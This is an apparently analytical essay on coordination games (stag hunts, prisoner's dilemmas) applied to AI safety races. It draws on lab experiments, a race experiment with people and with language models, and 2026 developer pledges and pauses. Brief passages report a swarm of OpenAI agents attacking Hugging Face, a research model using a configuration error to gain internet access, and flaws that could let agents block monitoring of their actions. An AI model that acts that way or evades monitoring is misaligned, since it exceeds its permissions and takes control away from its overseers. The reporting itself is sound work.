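The results contradict the strong version of Aumann's conclusion. When speakers wrote their messages before choosing, they kept 94% of their promises to choose stag. Listeners had good reason to trust them even in the hardest game, where a listener needed to be 88% confident that the speaker would choose stag, and speakers kept 79 of 89 promises (89%). Messages also removed most of the effect of b. With messages, subjects chose stag about 90% of the time in all three games, compared with 40%, 35% and 29% without them.

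When speakers had already chosen, only 57% of those who claimed to have chosen stag had done so, well below the 86% that listeners needed to justify choosing stag themselves. Of the six groups, two chose stag almost every time and two soon gave it up almost completely. The experiment suggests that listeners have less reason to believe reassurances from a developer that has already committed itself to a course than promises about future conduct.

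In the prisoner's dilemma, senders kept only about one promise in ten. Messages helped when keeping a promise was the best reply to being trusted, but not when breaking it paid more. Charness notes, however, that in other studies conversation increased contributions to a public good, where individuals also gain by contributing nothing. Experiments with written messages may therefore understate what personal contact can achieve in a dilemma.

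Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing*, reached a conclusion closer to Aumann's. Their test had a = 1,000, b = 0, c = 900 and d = 700, and both players sent messages at the same time. According to Charness, subjects promised stag 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, while subjects who couldn't send messages chose it 19% of the time. When both players promised stag, they chose it 50% of the time. With the payoffs that Cooper and colleagues had used, where hare earns 800 whatever the other player does, the figure was 96%.

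Clark and colleagues attribute this contrast to Aumann's condition, but the threshold also rose from 80% to 88%, which would by itself make subjects more cautious. Charness then repeated their game with written messages from one player. Every sender promised stag in every round, and both players chose it in 84% of pairs. A self-serving promise can therefore help players coordinate on stag, though people may find two simultaneous promises harder to interpret than one.

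Honest messages do not always help players coordinate on stag. In another game that Clark and colleagues tested, a player choosing hare did better if the partner also chose hare, and so had an incentive to announce that choice truthfully. Subjects said they would play stag only about half the time, and played it in about 30% of cases. Truthful messages can lead everyone to play hare by revealing that people expect coordination to fail.

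Whether one or both players should speak also depends on the payoffs. In the last 11 rounds of Cooper and colleagues' original game, messages from one player raised the share of pairs reaching the efficient outcome from 0% to 53%, and messages from both raised it to 90%. But when they added a cooperative action, one-way messages improved coordination, while two-way messages did not always do so. Rival developers usually make public statements to each other, which resembles the two-way case, where the evidence on self-serving promises is weakest.

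### Repeating a prisoner's dilemma

If the players in a prisoner's dilemma may meet again, each can make later cooperation depend on what the other does now. If the worked prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 12, 2, 13 and 7, has a 50% chance of another round after each one, an average of one more round follows the first.

A player could choose Unsafe in every round, or follow a conditionally safe strategy, which was to play safe in the first round and then copy the other player's previous choice. Two conditionally safe players expect a total of 24 each. If a conditionally safe player meets one who always chooses Unsafe, the first gets 2 in the first round and 7 in each later round, for an expected total of 9. The second gets 13 and then 7 in each later round, for an expected total of 20. Two players who always choose Unsafe expect 14 each.

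As in the RAND model, repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt between strategies, here with payoffs of 24, 9, 20 and 14. Conditional cooperation is the better choice if the other player is more than 5/(4 + 5), or 56%, likely to follow it too. Many researchers use a stricter strategy, called "grim", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. It gives the same totals here. The threshold depends on how likely the game is to continue:

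| Chance of another round | Confidence needed for conditional cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10% | None is enough |
| 25% | 88% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 75% | 26% |
| 90% | 10% |

When players choose between conditional cooperation and always playing Unsafe, conditional cooperation is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 17%, but it is risk-dominant only above 55%. Between these values, players can sustain cooperation if they expect it from each other, but always playing Unsafe is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to use either strategy.

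Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) examined how well this calculation predicts behaviour by combining data from fifteen articles on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. According to a summary by Dal Bó and colleagues, first-round cooperation was low and varied little with the threshold when grim was not risk-dominant against always defecting. When grim was risk-dominant, cooperation increased as the threshold fell, though it was still not certain. Risk dominance therefore predicts behaviour better here than in single stag hunts, where many subjects chose the efficient action even when it was not risk-dominant.

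*Coordination and Cooperation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports that subjects who choose stag in a simple stag hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated games. The paper suggests that uncertainty about the other player deters these subjects less. Earlier studies had found few personal characteristics that reliably predicted who would try to cooperate.

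In the earlier example of firms that deploy hidden progress after a lag, pacing stopped being risk-dominant at a much shorter lag than the one at which it stopped being an equilibrium. If firms behaved like the laboratory subjects, pacing would be uncommon well before the lag was long enough to rule it out as an equilibrium.

### Large stakes, unequal players and unknown payoffs

The laboratory payoffs were small. Subjects in Charness's experiment earned about $10 on average, and those in the main experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues earned about $34. A bad choice cost them a few dollars, and they could choose again in the next round. Their indifference to risk at these stakes is weak evidence of how a firm that could go bankrupt or a state that fears for its security would act.

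All the stag hunts described here were also symmetric, so both players needed the same confidence in each other. In the earlier example of unequal developers, mutual Safe was risk-dominant even though one developer needed 75% confidence in the other. A symmetric experiment can't test whether that developer would choose Safe.

Subjects in most of these experiments saw the exact payoffs and could assume their partners did too. The global-game argument for the risk-dominant action depends on players having private estimates of the payoffs, so frequent stag choices in a game with known payoffs do not refute it. Developers with different private estimates of the cost of precautions or the chance of a disaster could find coordination harder than the subjects did.

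Subjects in repeated experiments can also learn from many completed games, while a race to develop a particular technology may happen only once. In that case, first-round choices are the closer comparison. In the eight earlier experiments, 41% to 90% of subjects chose stag in the first round of games where hare was risk-dominant, and the share was usually lower after they had gained experience. But even if 60% choose stag, both players will do so in only 36% of randomly matched pairs, and in a mismatched pair the careful player, who chose stag, gets the worst payoff.

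## Race experiments with people and with language models

The subjects in those laboratory experiments chose between neutrally labelled actions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han instead asked people to act as rival technology companies and choose between actions called Safe and Unsafe. A later study gave language models the same task. The task comes from the evolutionary model of a safety race, so its payoffs show where efficiency and risk dominance should favour different actions.

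### The race and its payoffs

Participants played online in pairs. In each round, both chose at the same time and then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid a small income:

| Own action | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The company that moved furthest won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied companies split it. Choosing Unsafe did not end the race sooner, so speed mattered only for finishing ahead of the rival.

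A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A company that lost the race kept its income, however often it had played Unsafe.

The simplest analysis supposes that each company plays either Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout. Two careful companies then expect 59 each, from half the prize and nine rounds of income. If the maximum risk is p, the expected payoffs are:

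| Own strategy | Rival always plays Safe | Rival always plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that mutual Safe gives a higher payoff than mutual Unsafe when p is above 0.13 and becomes an equilibrium at about 0.515. Mutual Unsafe stops being an equilibrium when p is above 0.92. They do not work out which equilibrium is risk-dominant, but their payoffs imply that mutual Safe is when p is above 0.66. Above that value, 59 + 5.4 exceeds 189.6(1 − p), so Safe does better against a rival equally likely to use either strategy.

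The three treatments therefore fall into three different situations:

| Maximum risk | Each gets from mutual Safe | Each gets from mutual Unsafe | Game | Belief threshold for Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | Unsafe is dominant and better for both | None is enough |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | Stag hunt, mutual Unsafe risk-dominant | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | Stag hunt, mutual Safe risk-dominant | 3% |

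If people followed risk dominance in this two-strategy game, they would mostly play Unsafe at 60% and Safe at 90%. If they followed payoff dominance, they would play Safe at both.

### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected people's attitudes to risk to affect their choices. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions from the second round onward, made by 338 people in 172 pairs.

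The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. With samples of this size, the true difference could be about six percentage points in either direction, or somewhat more because partners influence each other. Even that would be far smaller than a switch from mostly Unsafe to mostly Safe. The high rate of Unsafe choices at both risk levels also counts against payoff dominance, which predicts that nearly everyone would play Safe.

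Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points. This choice measured their attitude to risk, but it did not predict Unsafe play. Similarly, attitudes to risk had little effect in the stag hunts with lottery payments.

The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing that behaviour differed from their model's predictions. Participants in that treatment chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, about eight percentage points more than in the other two treatments. The difference was statistically significant in direct comparisons but not in the regressions that controlled for participants' characteristics. The treatments also ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed sample at 10% risk and 23% at 60%, although nationality did not itself predict Unsafe play. The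 results are therefore only weak evidence that people chose Unsafe more often when it was efficient.

### The rival's last move, position and first move

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked at how choices changed during a race. They had not preregistered these analyses and present the results as associations rather than causal effects.

Choosing Unsafe was most clearly associated with the rival's previous action. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had played Unsafe as after it had played Safe. On this estimate, someone who played Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would play it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. When a separate regression allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe, the comparable estimate is roughly halved and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the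 apparent response to the rival may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to play Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind leads people to play Unsafe is weaker. When both participants had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. This result is barely significant with the participant's first move in the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.11). The same regression estimates the opposite relationship after a participant's own Unsafe move, with people who were further ahead more likely to play Unsafe again. The effect of position is hard to separate from a participant's inclination to play Unsafe, because people who often play Unsafe also tend to get ahead.

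Participants who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later, with about a third higher odds in the simplest regression. The association weakened once the analysis included the rival's last move and the state of the race.

These variables leave most of the variation unexplained. *Humans Are More Diverse*, the study with language models by Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, trained a statistical model on the human data to predict a player's next choice from both players' last moves, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. Its balanced accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

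The experiment also cannot show how much of the carelessness came from competition, because every participant had a rival and the prize never changed. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but they acknowledge that they varied only the private risk.

### Why the experiment is a weak test of equilibrium selection

Participants could change their action during the race, so the two-strategy game leaves out most of what they could do. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that respond to the rival. One is the conditionally safe strategy from the earlier model. The other, which they call "conditionally antisocial safe", starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last action.

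Always playing Safe is never an equilibrium when companies can use the aggressive opening. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a company using this opening plays Unsafe once, gains a half-step lead and keeps it to the end. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one Unsafe choice carries a 10% chance of a setback. The company's expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 if it always played Safe.

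The aggressive opening is less profitable against a company that copies its rival, because that company answers an Unsafe move with one of its own. Whether the opening is still worthwhile depends on the risk. At a maximum risk of 60%, two conditionally safe companies each have an expected payoff of 59. If one switches to the aggressive opening, the two take turns playing Unsafe and the one that switched expects about 62, so mutual conditional safety is not an equilibrium. In every equilibrium of the four-strategy game, both companies play Unsafe in every round and expect about 27 each.

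When the risk of a setback is 90%, the conditionally safe strategy is the only equilibrium. It does well even against a company that always plays Unsafe. After its one Safe move, it stays half a step behind, so it never wins the prize but avoids the setback that nearly always follows a win. Its expected payoff against that company is 16.6, compared with only 6.8 for always playing Unsafe.

With these four strategies, the 60% race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, and the 90% race has a single equilibrium, in which both companies are careful. So neither treatment offers a choice between an efficient equilibrium and a risk-dominant one, and the lack of a difference in behaviour between them is little evidence about which selection criterion people use. It does conflict with the prediction that people play the equilibria of the four-strategy game.

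### How much noise the four-strategy model needs

Fernández Domingos and Han put the four strategies into a population of 100 imitators, using the same copying rule as the earlier evolutionary model. With strong imitation, always Unsafe is the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10%, the aggressive opening at 60% and the conditionally safe strategy at 90%. Two companies that both open aggressively keep copying each other's Unsafe moves, so the change from 10% to 60% hardly affects behaviour:

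| Maximum risk | Unsafe predicted with strong imitation | Unsafe chosen by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The model fits the data better only when imitation is very weak. In the best fit, the strength of imitation, β, falls from 2 to 0.01, and the rate at which people try a random strategy rises from 2% to 5%. If one person earns 59 and another earns 27, the poorer one is almost certain to copy the richer one after comparing earnings when β is 2, but does so only 58% of the time, close to chance, when β is 0.01.

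With so much noise, the model can easily match the human data. If all four strategies were equally common, half of all choices would be Unsafe at every risk level, because each strategy has a counterpart with Safe and Unsafe swapped. A population that chose strategies at random would therefore be within 14 percentage points of the human rate in every treatment. The fitted model also reproduces the higher rate of Unsafe at 10% risk, but this is weak evidence that people used these four strategies or learned by imitation.

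### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include both authors of the human experiment, had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. Each model played 30 races. Most of the seven are smaller, cheaper models, and the exceptions include Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The five models from OpenAI and Google chose Unsafe at these rates:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
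|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The three Google models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but each still chose it more than half the time at 90% risk. The risk level had no consistent effect on the two OpenAI models. Over the first five rounds, averaged across all risk levels, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people.

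Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Its average Unsafe rate of 33% across the three treatments suggests that it also rarely played Unsafe at 60%. If so, it chose the efficient outcome of the two-strategy game in all three treatments, including the one where mutual Unsafe is risk-dominant. But two copies of a model that see the same information are likely to choose alike, which removes much of the danger of being the only careful company, so these races do not show what the model would do against a rival it had reason to distrust.

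Players with similar averages can also behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time in the first five rounds, close to the human rate of 56%. But the rival's previous move had 48% of the predictive weight in the statistical model of human choices and only 7% in the one for GPT-5.4-nano. The factor with the most weight was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the risk level for two of the Google models.

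People were more varied than any single language model. Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of 760 players' races into eleven patterns, leaving 98 unclassified. All eleven patterns occurred among the 340 people in that comparison, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A study that used copies of one language model to represent a population of developers would therefore miss much of the disagreement that makes coordination difficult.

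### Whether the models understand the race

A model can return a valid action without having worked out what the action will lead to. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
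| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Risk dominance compares expected payoffs, and calculating them was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's weakest skill. Its accuracy across all tasks was 52.1% when it had to do the arithmetic itself and 75.6% when the prompt included the correct calculation. This model is not one of the seven in the main comparison, and the study does not report the same audit for those seven, so how well they understood the race is unknown.

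The wording of the task could also change behaviour when the rules stayed the same. Qwen never chose Unsafe, at any level of risk, when the prompt described a technology race, but it chose Unsafe up to about 33% of the time in other stories with the same rules. In a version that replaced the action names with the letters P and Q, six of the stories led to different play from an abstract description when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. The model had failed a comprehension test for this version, so its choices may have had little to do with the payoffs.

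Instructions about character had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues told models that the company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model, with an increase of 81.6 points for Claude Opus 5. But among people, measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to behaviour. If a developer delegated decisions to such a model, the developer's instructions could matter more than any general tendency the model had towards caution.

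### Races with three to five models

Pham and colleagues also ran larger races with two of the OpenAI models, again against copies of themselves. Averaged over the three risk levels, the rates of Unsafe were:

| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither language model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the group grew, although the evolutionary model predicts that caution is harder to sustain among more teams. Each combination of language model, group size and risk level had only ten races. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe much more often here than in its two-player races, but the two sets of races were not run as a matched comparison.

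Adding players also lowers what careful companies earn in each round, as in the earlier model. Three careful companies earn 0.33 each per round, four earn nothing and five lose 0.2. When companies choose between always Safe and always Unsafe, mutual Safe is an equilibrium if the maximum risk is above 0.515 with two companies, 0.69 with three and 0.83 with five. The 60% race is therefore a stag hunt for two companies and a prisoner's dilemma for three or more, while the 90% race is a stag hunt for every group size tested. Despite this difference, each language model chose Unsafe about as often in the 60% race as in the 90% race.

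In these larger races, GPT-5-nano's choices gave some support to the idea that companies take more risks when they fall behind. When the prompt did not describe the executive's character, the model chose Unsafe 19.7% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33.1% when in last place. When the prompt described the executive as bold, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63.2% of the time when leading or tied and 50.2% when in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that the pattern reversed because the players that become leaders are those that choose Unsafe most often, a problem that also affects the human results on position.

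### Language models in stag hunts

Simple stag hunts require less calculation than the race, but how the options are labelled can still affect the result. In *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) tested four models that are now old, including GPT-4o, in a stag hunt with a = 5, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 2. Hare is risk-dominant in this game, since choosing stag requires 67% confidence that the other player will too. The researchers varied the order of the labels A and B, and which of them meant stag. When it had to answer without reasoning first, GPT-4o chose whichever label came second about three quarters of the time.

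When the prompt asked for reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo each chose stag about 80% of the time on average. Herr and colleagues think the models did so because stag had the largest possible payoff, not because they tend to cooperate. In a stag hunt, the action with the largest possible payoff is also the efficient one. Some of the prompts also told the players to value their common gain, which would encourage stag. A high rate of stag therefore does not by itself show that a model expects its partner to cooperate.

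More recent studies have not fully settled this problem. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), models exchange short messages before choosing, and stag is always labelled A and listed first. The paper lists the untested effect of labels and order as an open question. Its stag hunt has payoffs of 5, 0, 3 and 1, which give a threshold of 33%. Stag is therefore both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, so choosing it does not show which criterion a model follows. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS leaned towards the mutually better equilibrium in games with several equilibria, as did a panel of people.

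In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) dealt with the labelling problem by randomizing the labels and their order in each trial. The study covered 25 models and 38 games, including two stag hunts. The models' success rates in the group of coordination games ranged from 62% to 85%. That group also includes games in which the players' interests conflict, such as matching pennies, so these rates do not measure how often the models chose stag.

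The models differed far more in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5% of the time. Claude behaved much like a conditionally safe player, cooperating in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected. Affonso tested the larger models only against opponents with fixed strategies, and only once in each combination of game and opponent. Cooperation also changed between versions of Google's Flash models, rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

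These dispositions did not carry over to the safety race. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, but of the seven models in the race it played Unsafe least often, 17% of the time in the first five rounds. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in more than half of its choices in Affonso's games, yet played Unsafe 73% of the time in the same rounds of the race. Playing Safe in the race lowers a company's own risk of a setback, a private benefit that cooperation lacks in a prisoner's dilemma. The names of the actions may matter too, since Affonso's games used neutral letters and a model may have learned to prefer anything called "safe".

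## What AI developers and other technology firms have said and done

Researchers set the payoffs in an experiment, but outsiders cannot look up a real AI company's payoffs. They have to infer which game the company is playing from what it says and does.

### What conduct can reveal

A developer that would stop if its rivals stopped, but not otherwise, has the preferences of a stag-hunt player (a is above c, and d is above b). One that stops while its rivals race must prefer b to d, and probably finds Safe worthwhile whatever they do. One that would carry on even if everyone else stopped prefers c to a, so Unsafe is probably dominant for it. Each kind of conduct also has other explanations:

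| Conduct | Payoffs it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "I would stop if the others did" | Stag hunt | The speaker expects never to have to do it, so saying it costs nothing |
| Stopping alone | Safe pays regardless | A security failure, a legal order or bad publicity |
| Refusing to stop even if others do | Unsafe is dominant | Doubt that the others really would stop, or bargaining for better terms |

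Executives often make a weaker claim than the one in the first row. "It would be better if everyone slowed down" means only that the payoff when all developers hold back (a) is larger than the payoff when none do (d), which is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. To tell the two games apart, an observer needs to know whether the developer would still hold back once its rivals had done so.

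A developer's statement is weaker evidence of its payoffs the more often developers with different payoffs would say the same thing. Suppose an observer thinks a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma are equally likely, then hears a developer say it would stop if its rivals did. If 90% of developers in a stag hunt would say this, and 80% of those in a prisoner's dilemma would, the probability of a stag hunt rises only from 50% to 53%. If the developer instead makes a sacrifice that 30% of developers in a stag hunt would make, but only 10% of those in a prisoner's dilemma, the probability rises from 50% to 75%.

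### From Davos to the July letter

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, appeared together at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination". Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline. When the interviewer told him that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He added that if the United States stopped selling chips to those adversaries, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

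On another panel, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered, "I think so." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh take the remarks to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which would make the race a stag hunt. Hassabis's answer fits both readings, because it implies only that he prefers everyone pausing to everyone racing (a > d). Fudenberg and Koh also present Amodei as agreeing with Hassabis about a pause, but Amodei had agreed to a slower pace, which is a smaller concession.

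Amodei's remarks are better evidence of his beliefs than of his payoffs. He trusts one rival to reciprocate and doubts that anyone could hold the others to a deal. Distrusting even one of several rivals may be enough to make racing the better reply.

A month later, Anthropic changed its policy in a way that fits this reasoning. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February, dropped the company's promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old rule suited a developer for which Safe is the better choice whatever its rival does. Under the new one, the decision depends on t, the business that a careful developer loses to a faster rival, which is small when the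 rival is far behind. But Anthropic's payoffs may not have changed, and the company may only have stopped making a promise it no longer expected to keep.

By July, Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who head the three leading laboratories, had all called in writing for regulation of the most advanced AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that they published their proposals within five weeks of one another, while the US government twice intervened to restrict or delay access to new models. A delay under such an order doesn't show what the developer would have preferred.

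Staff from rival companies then signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which by September had more than 1,300 signatures from computer scientists. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not ask any company to slow down at the time, and a policy specialist who had spoken to many signatories said they did not want a pause. Employees' payoffs also differ from their employer's.

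A request for regulation is hard to interpret because developers could have different motives for making one. A developer in a stag hunt might want the government to assure it that rivals will be careful, while one in a prisoner's dilemma might want the government to punish careless rivals. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who see a third motive, since intervention could mainly protect the profits of leading firms.

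### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The first pause followed an incident in July, when a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes suspending some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It announced that suspension, which lasted two weeks, on 18 August, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

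The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The company resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

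A security failure can make a short pause worthwhile for a company that would otherwise race, so OpenAI's eleven-day pause may not mean that Safe is its best choice whatever its rivals do. In the worked stag hunt, a developer that is careful alone loses a net 3. If a breach raises r, the developer's own accident risk, from 2 to 6, it gains a net 1 instead, and Safe is dominant. Once repairs bring r back to 2, mutual Unsafe is risk-dominant again. Eleven days also give rivals little time to win customers, so the pause is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if caution meant a year's delay.

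Outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's repairs either. On 22 October, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents block monitoring of hundreds of their actions. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

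### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with much the same access as employees. It then moves to common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and finally to coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step.

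Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman's pledge looks like conditional cooperation, since he matched a rival's step soon after the rival took it. But admitting evaluators does not itself slow a company down, and neither OpenAI nor its rival had committed to a particular pace.

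Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. His position could mean that Unsafe is dominant for Meta, or that he thinks mutual restraint would leave the companies no better off. Yet he also said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A developer can reject a general slowdown and still think it worthwhile to be cautious when it has a particular problem to fix.

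Governments responded less warmly than companies. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mutual restraint on these terms may keep the trailing side behind. Its payoff from mutual restraint, a, could then be lower than d, in which case the race would not be a stag hunt even if the leader sincerely wanted to slow down.

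On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump had refused a slowdown and Meta's head saw no need for one, so signing the accord is weak evidence that a developer would slow down.

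### Whether the evaluators got in

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

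METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

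Monitoring is difficult in a race because a rival needs information before it can trust a developer's restraint, but some of that information would also help the rival go faster. An evaluator may be able to confirm a simple fact, such as whether a training run has started, without revealing how the model works. It is much harder to show convincingly how fast a company's research is moving without revealing what makes it fast. The commentator thezvi judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are doing some good by letting evaluators in but have not delivered the full access they promised.

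### A delay without an incident

In November, Anthropic went further than monitoring and postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. It said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a leading developer will sometimes hold back alone.

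The delay was still limited. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued while dozens of technical staff moved to safety and related work. Part of the purpose was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. A company has commercial reasons to prevent such theft regardless of what its rivals do.

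Outsiders could not see the original schedule either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's documents are the only source for both the plan and the delay, and that the company released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The article still argues that something was postponed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. Because of the same legal risk, this warning is better evidence that t is positive than a speech would be.

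Anthropic also said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei asked for a law that would make all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days. If the longer wait benefited Anthropic regardless of what others did, Anthropic could have adopted it alone. That it committed to only 14 days suggests that competition makes the longer wait disadvantageous. A developer could ask for such a law in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, so the request doesn't show which game developers are in.

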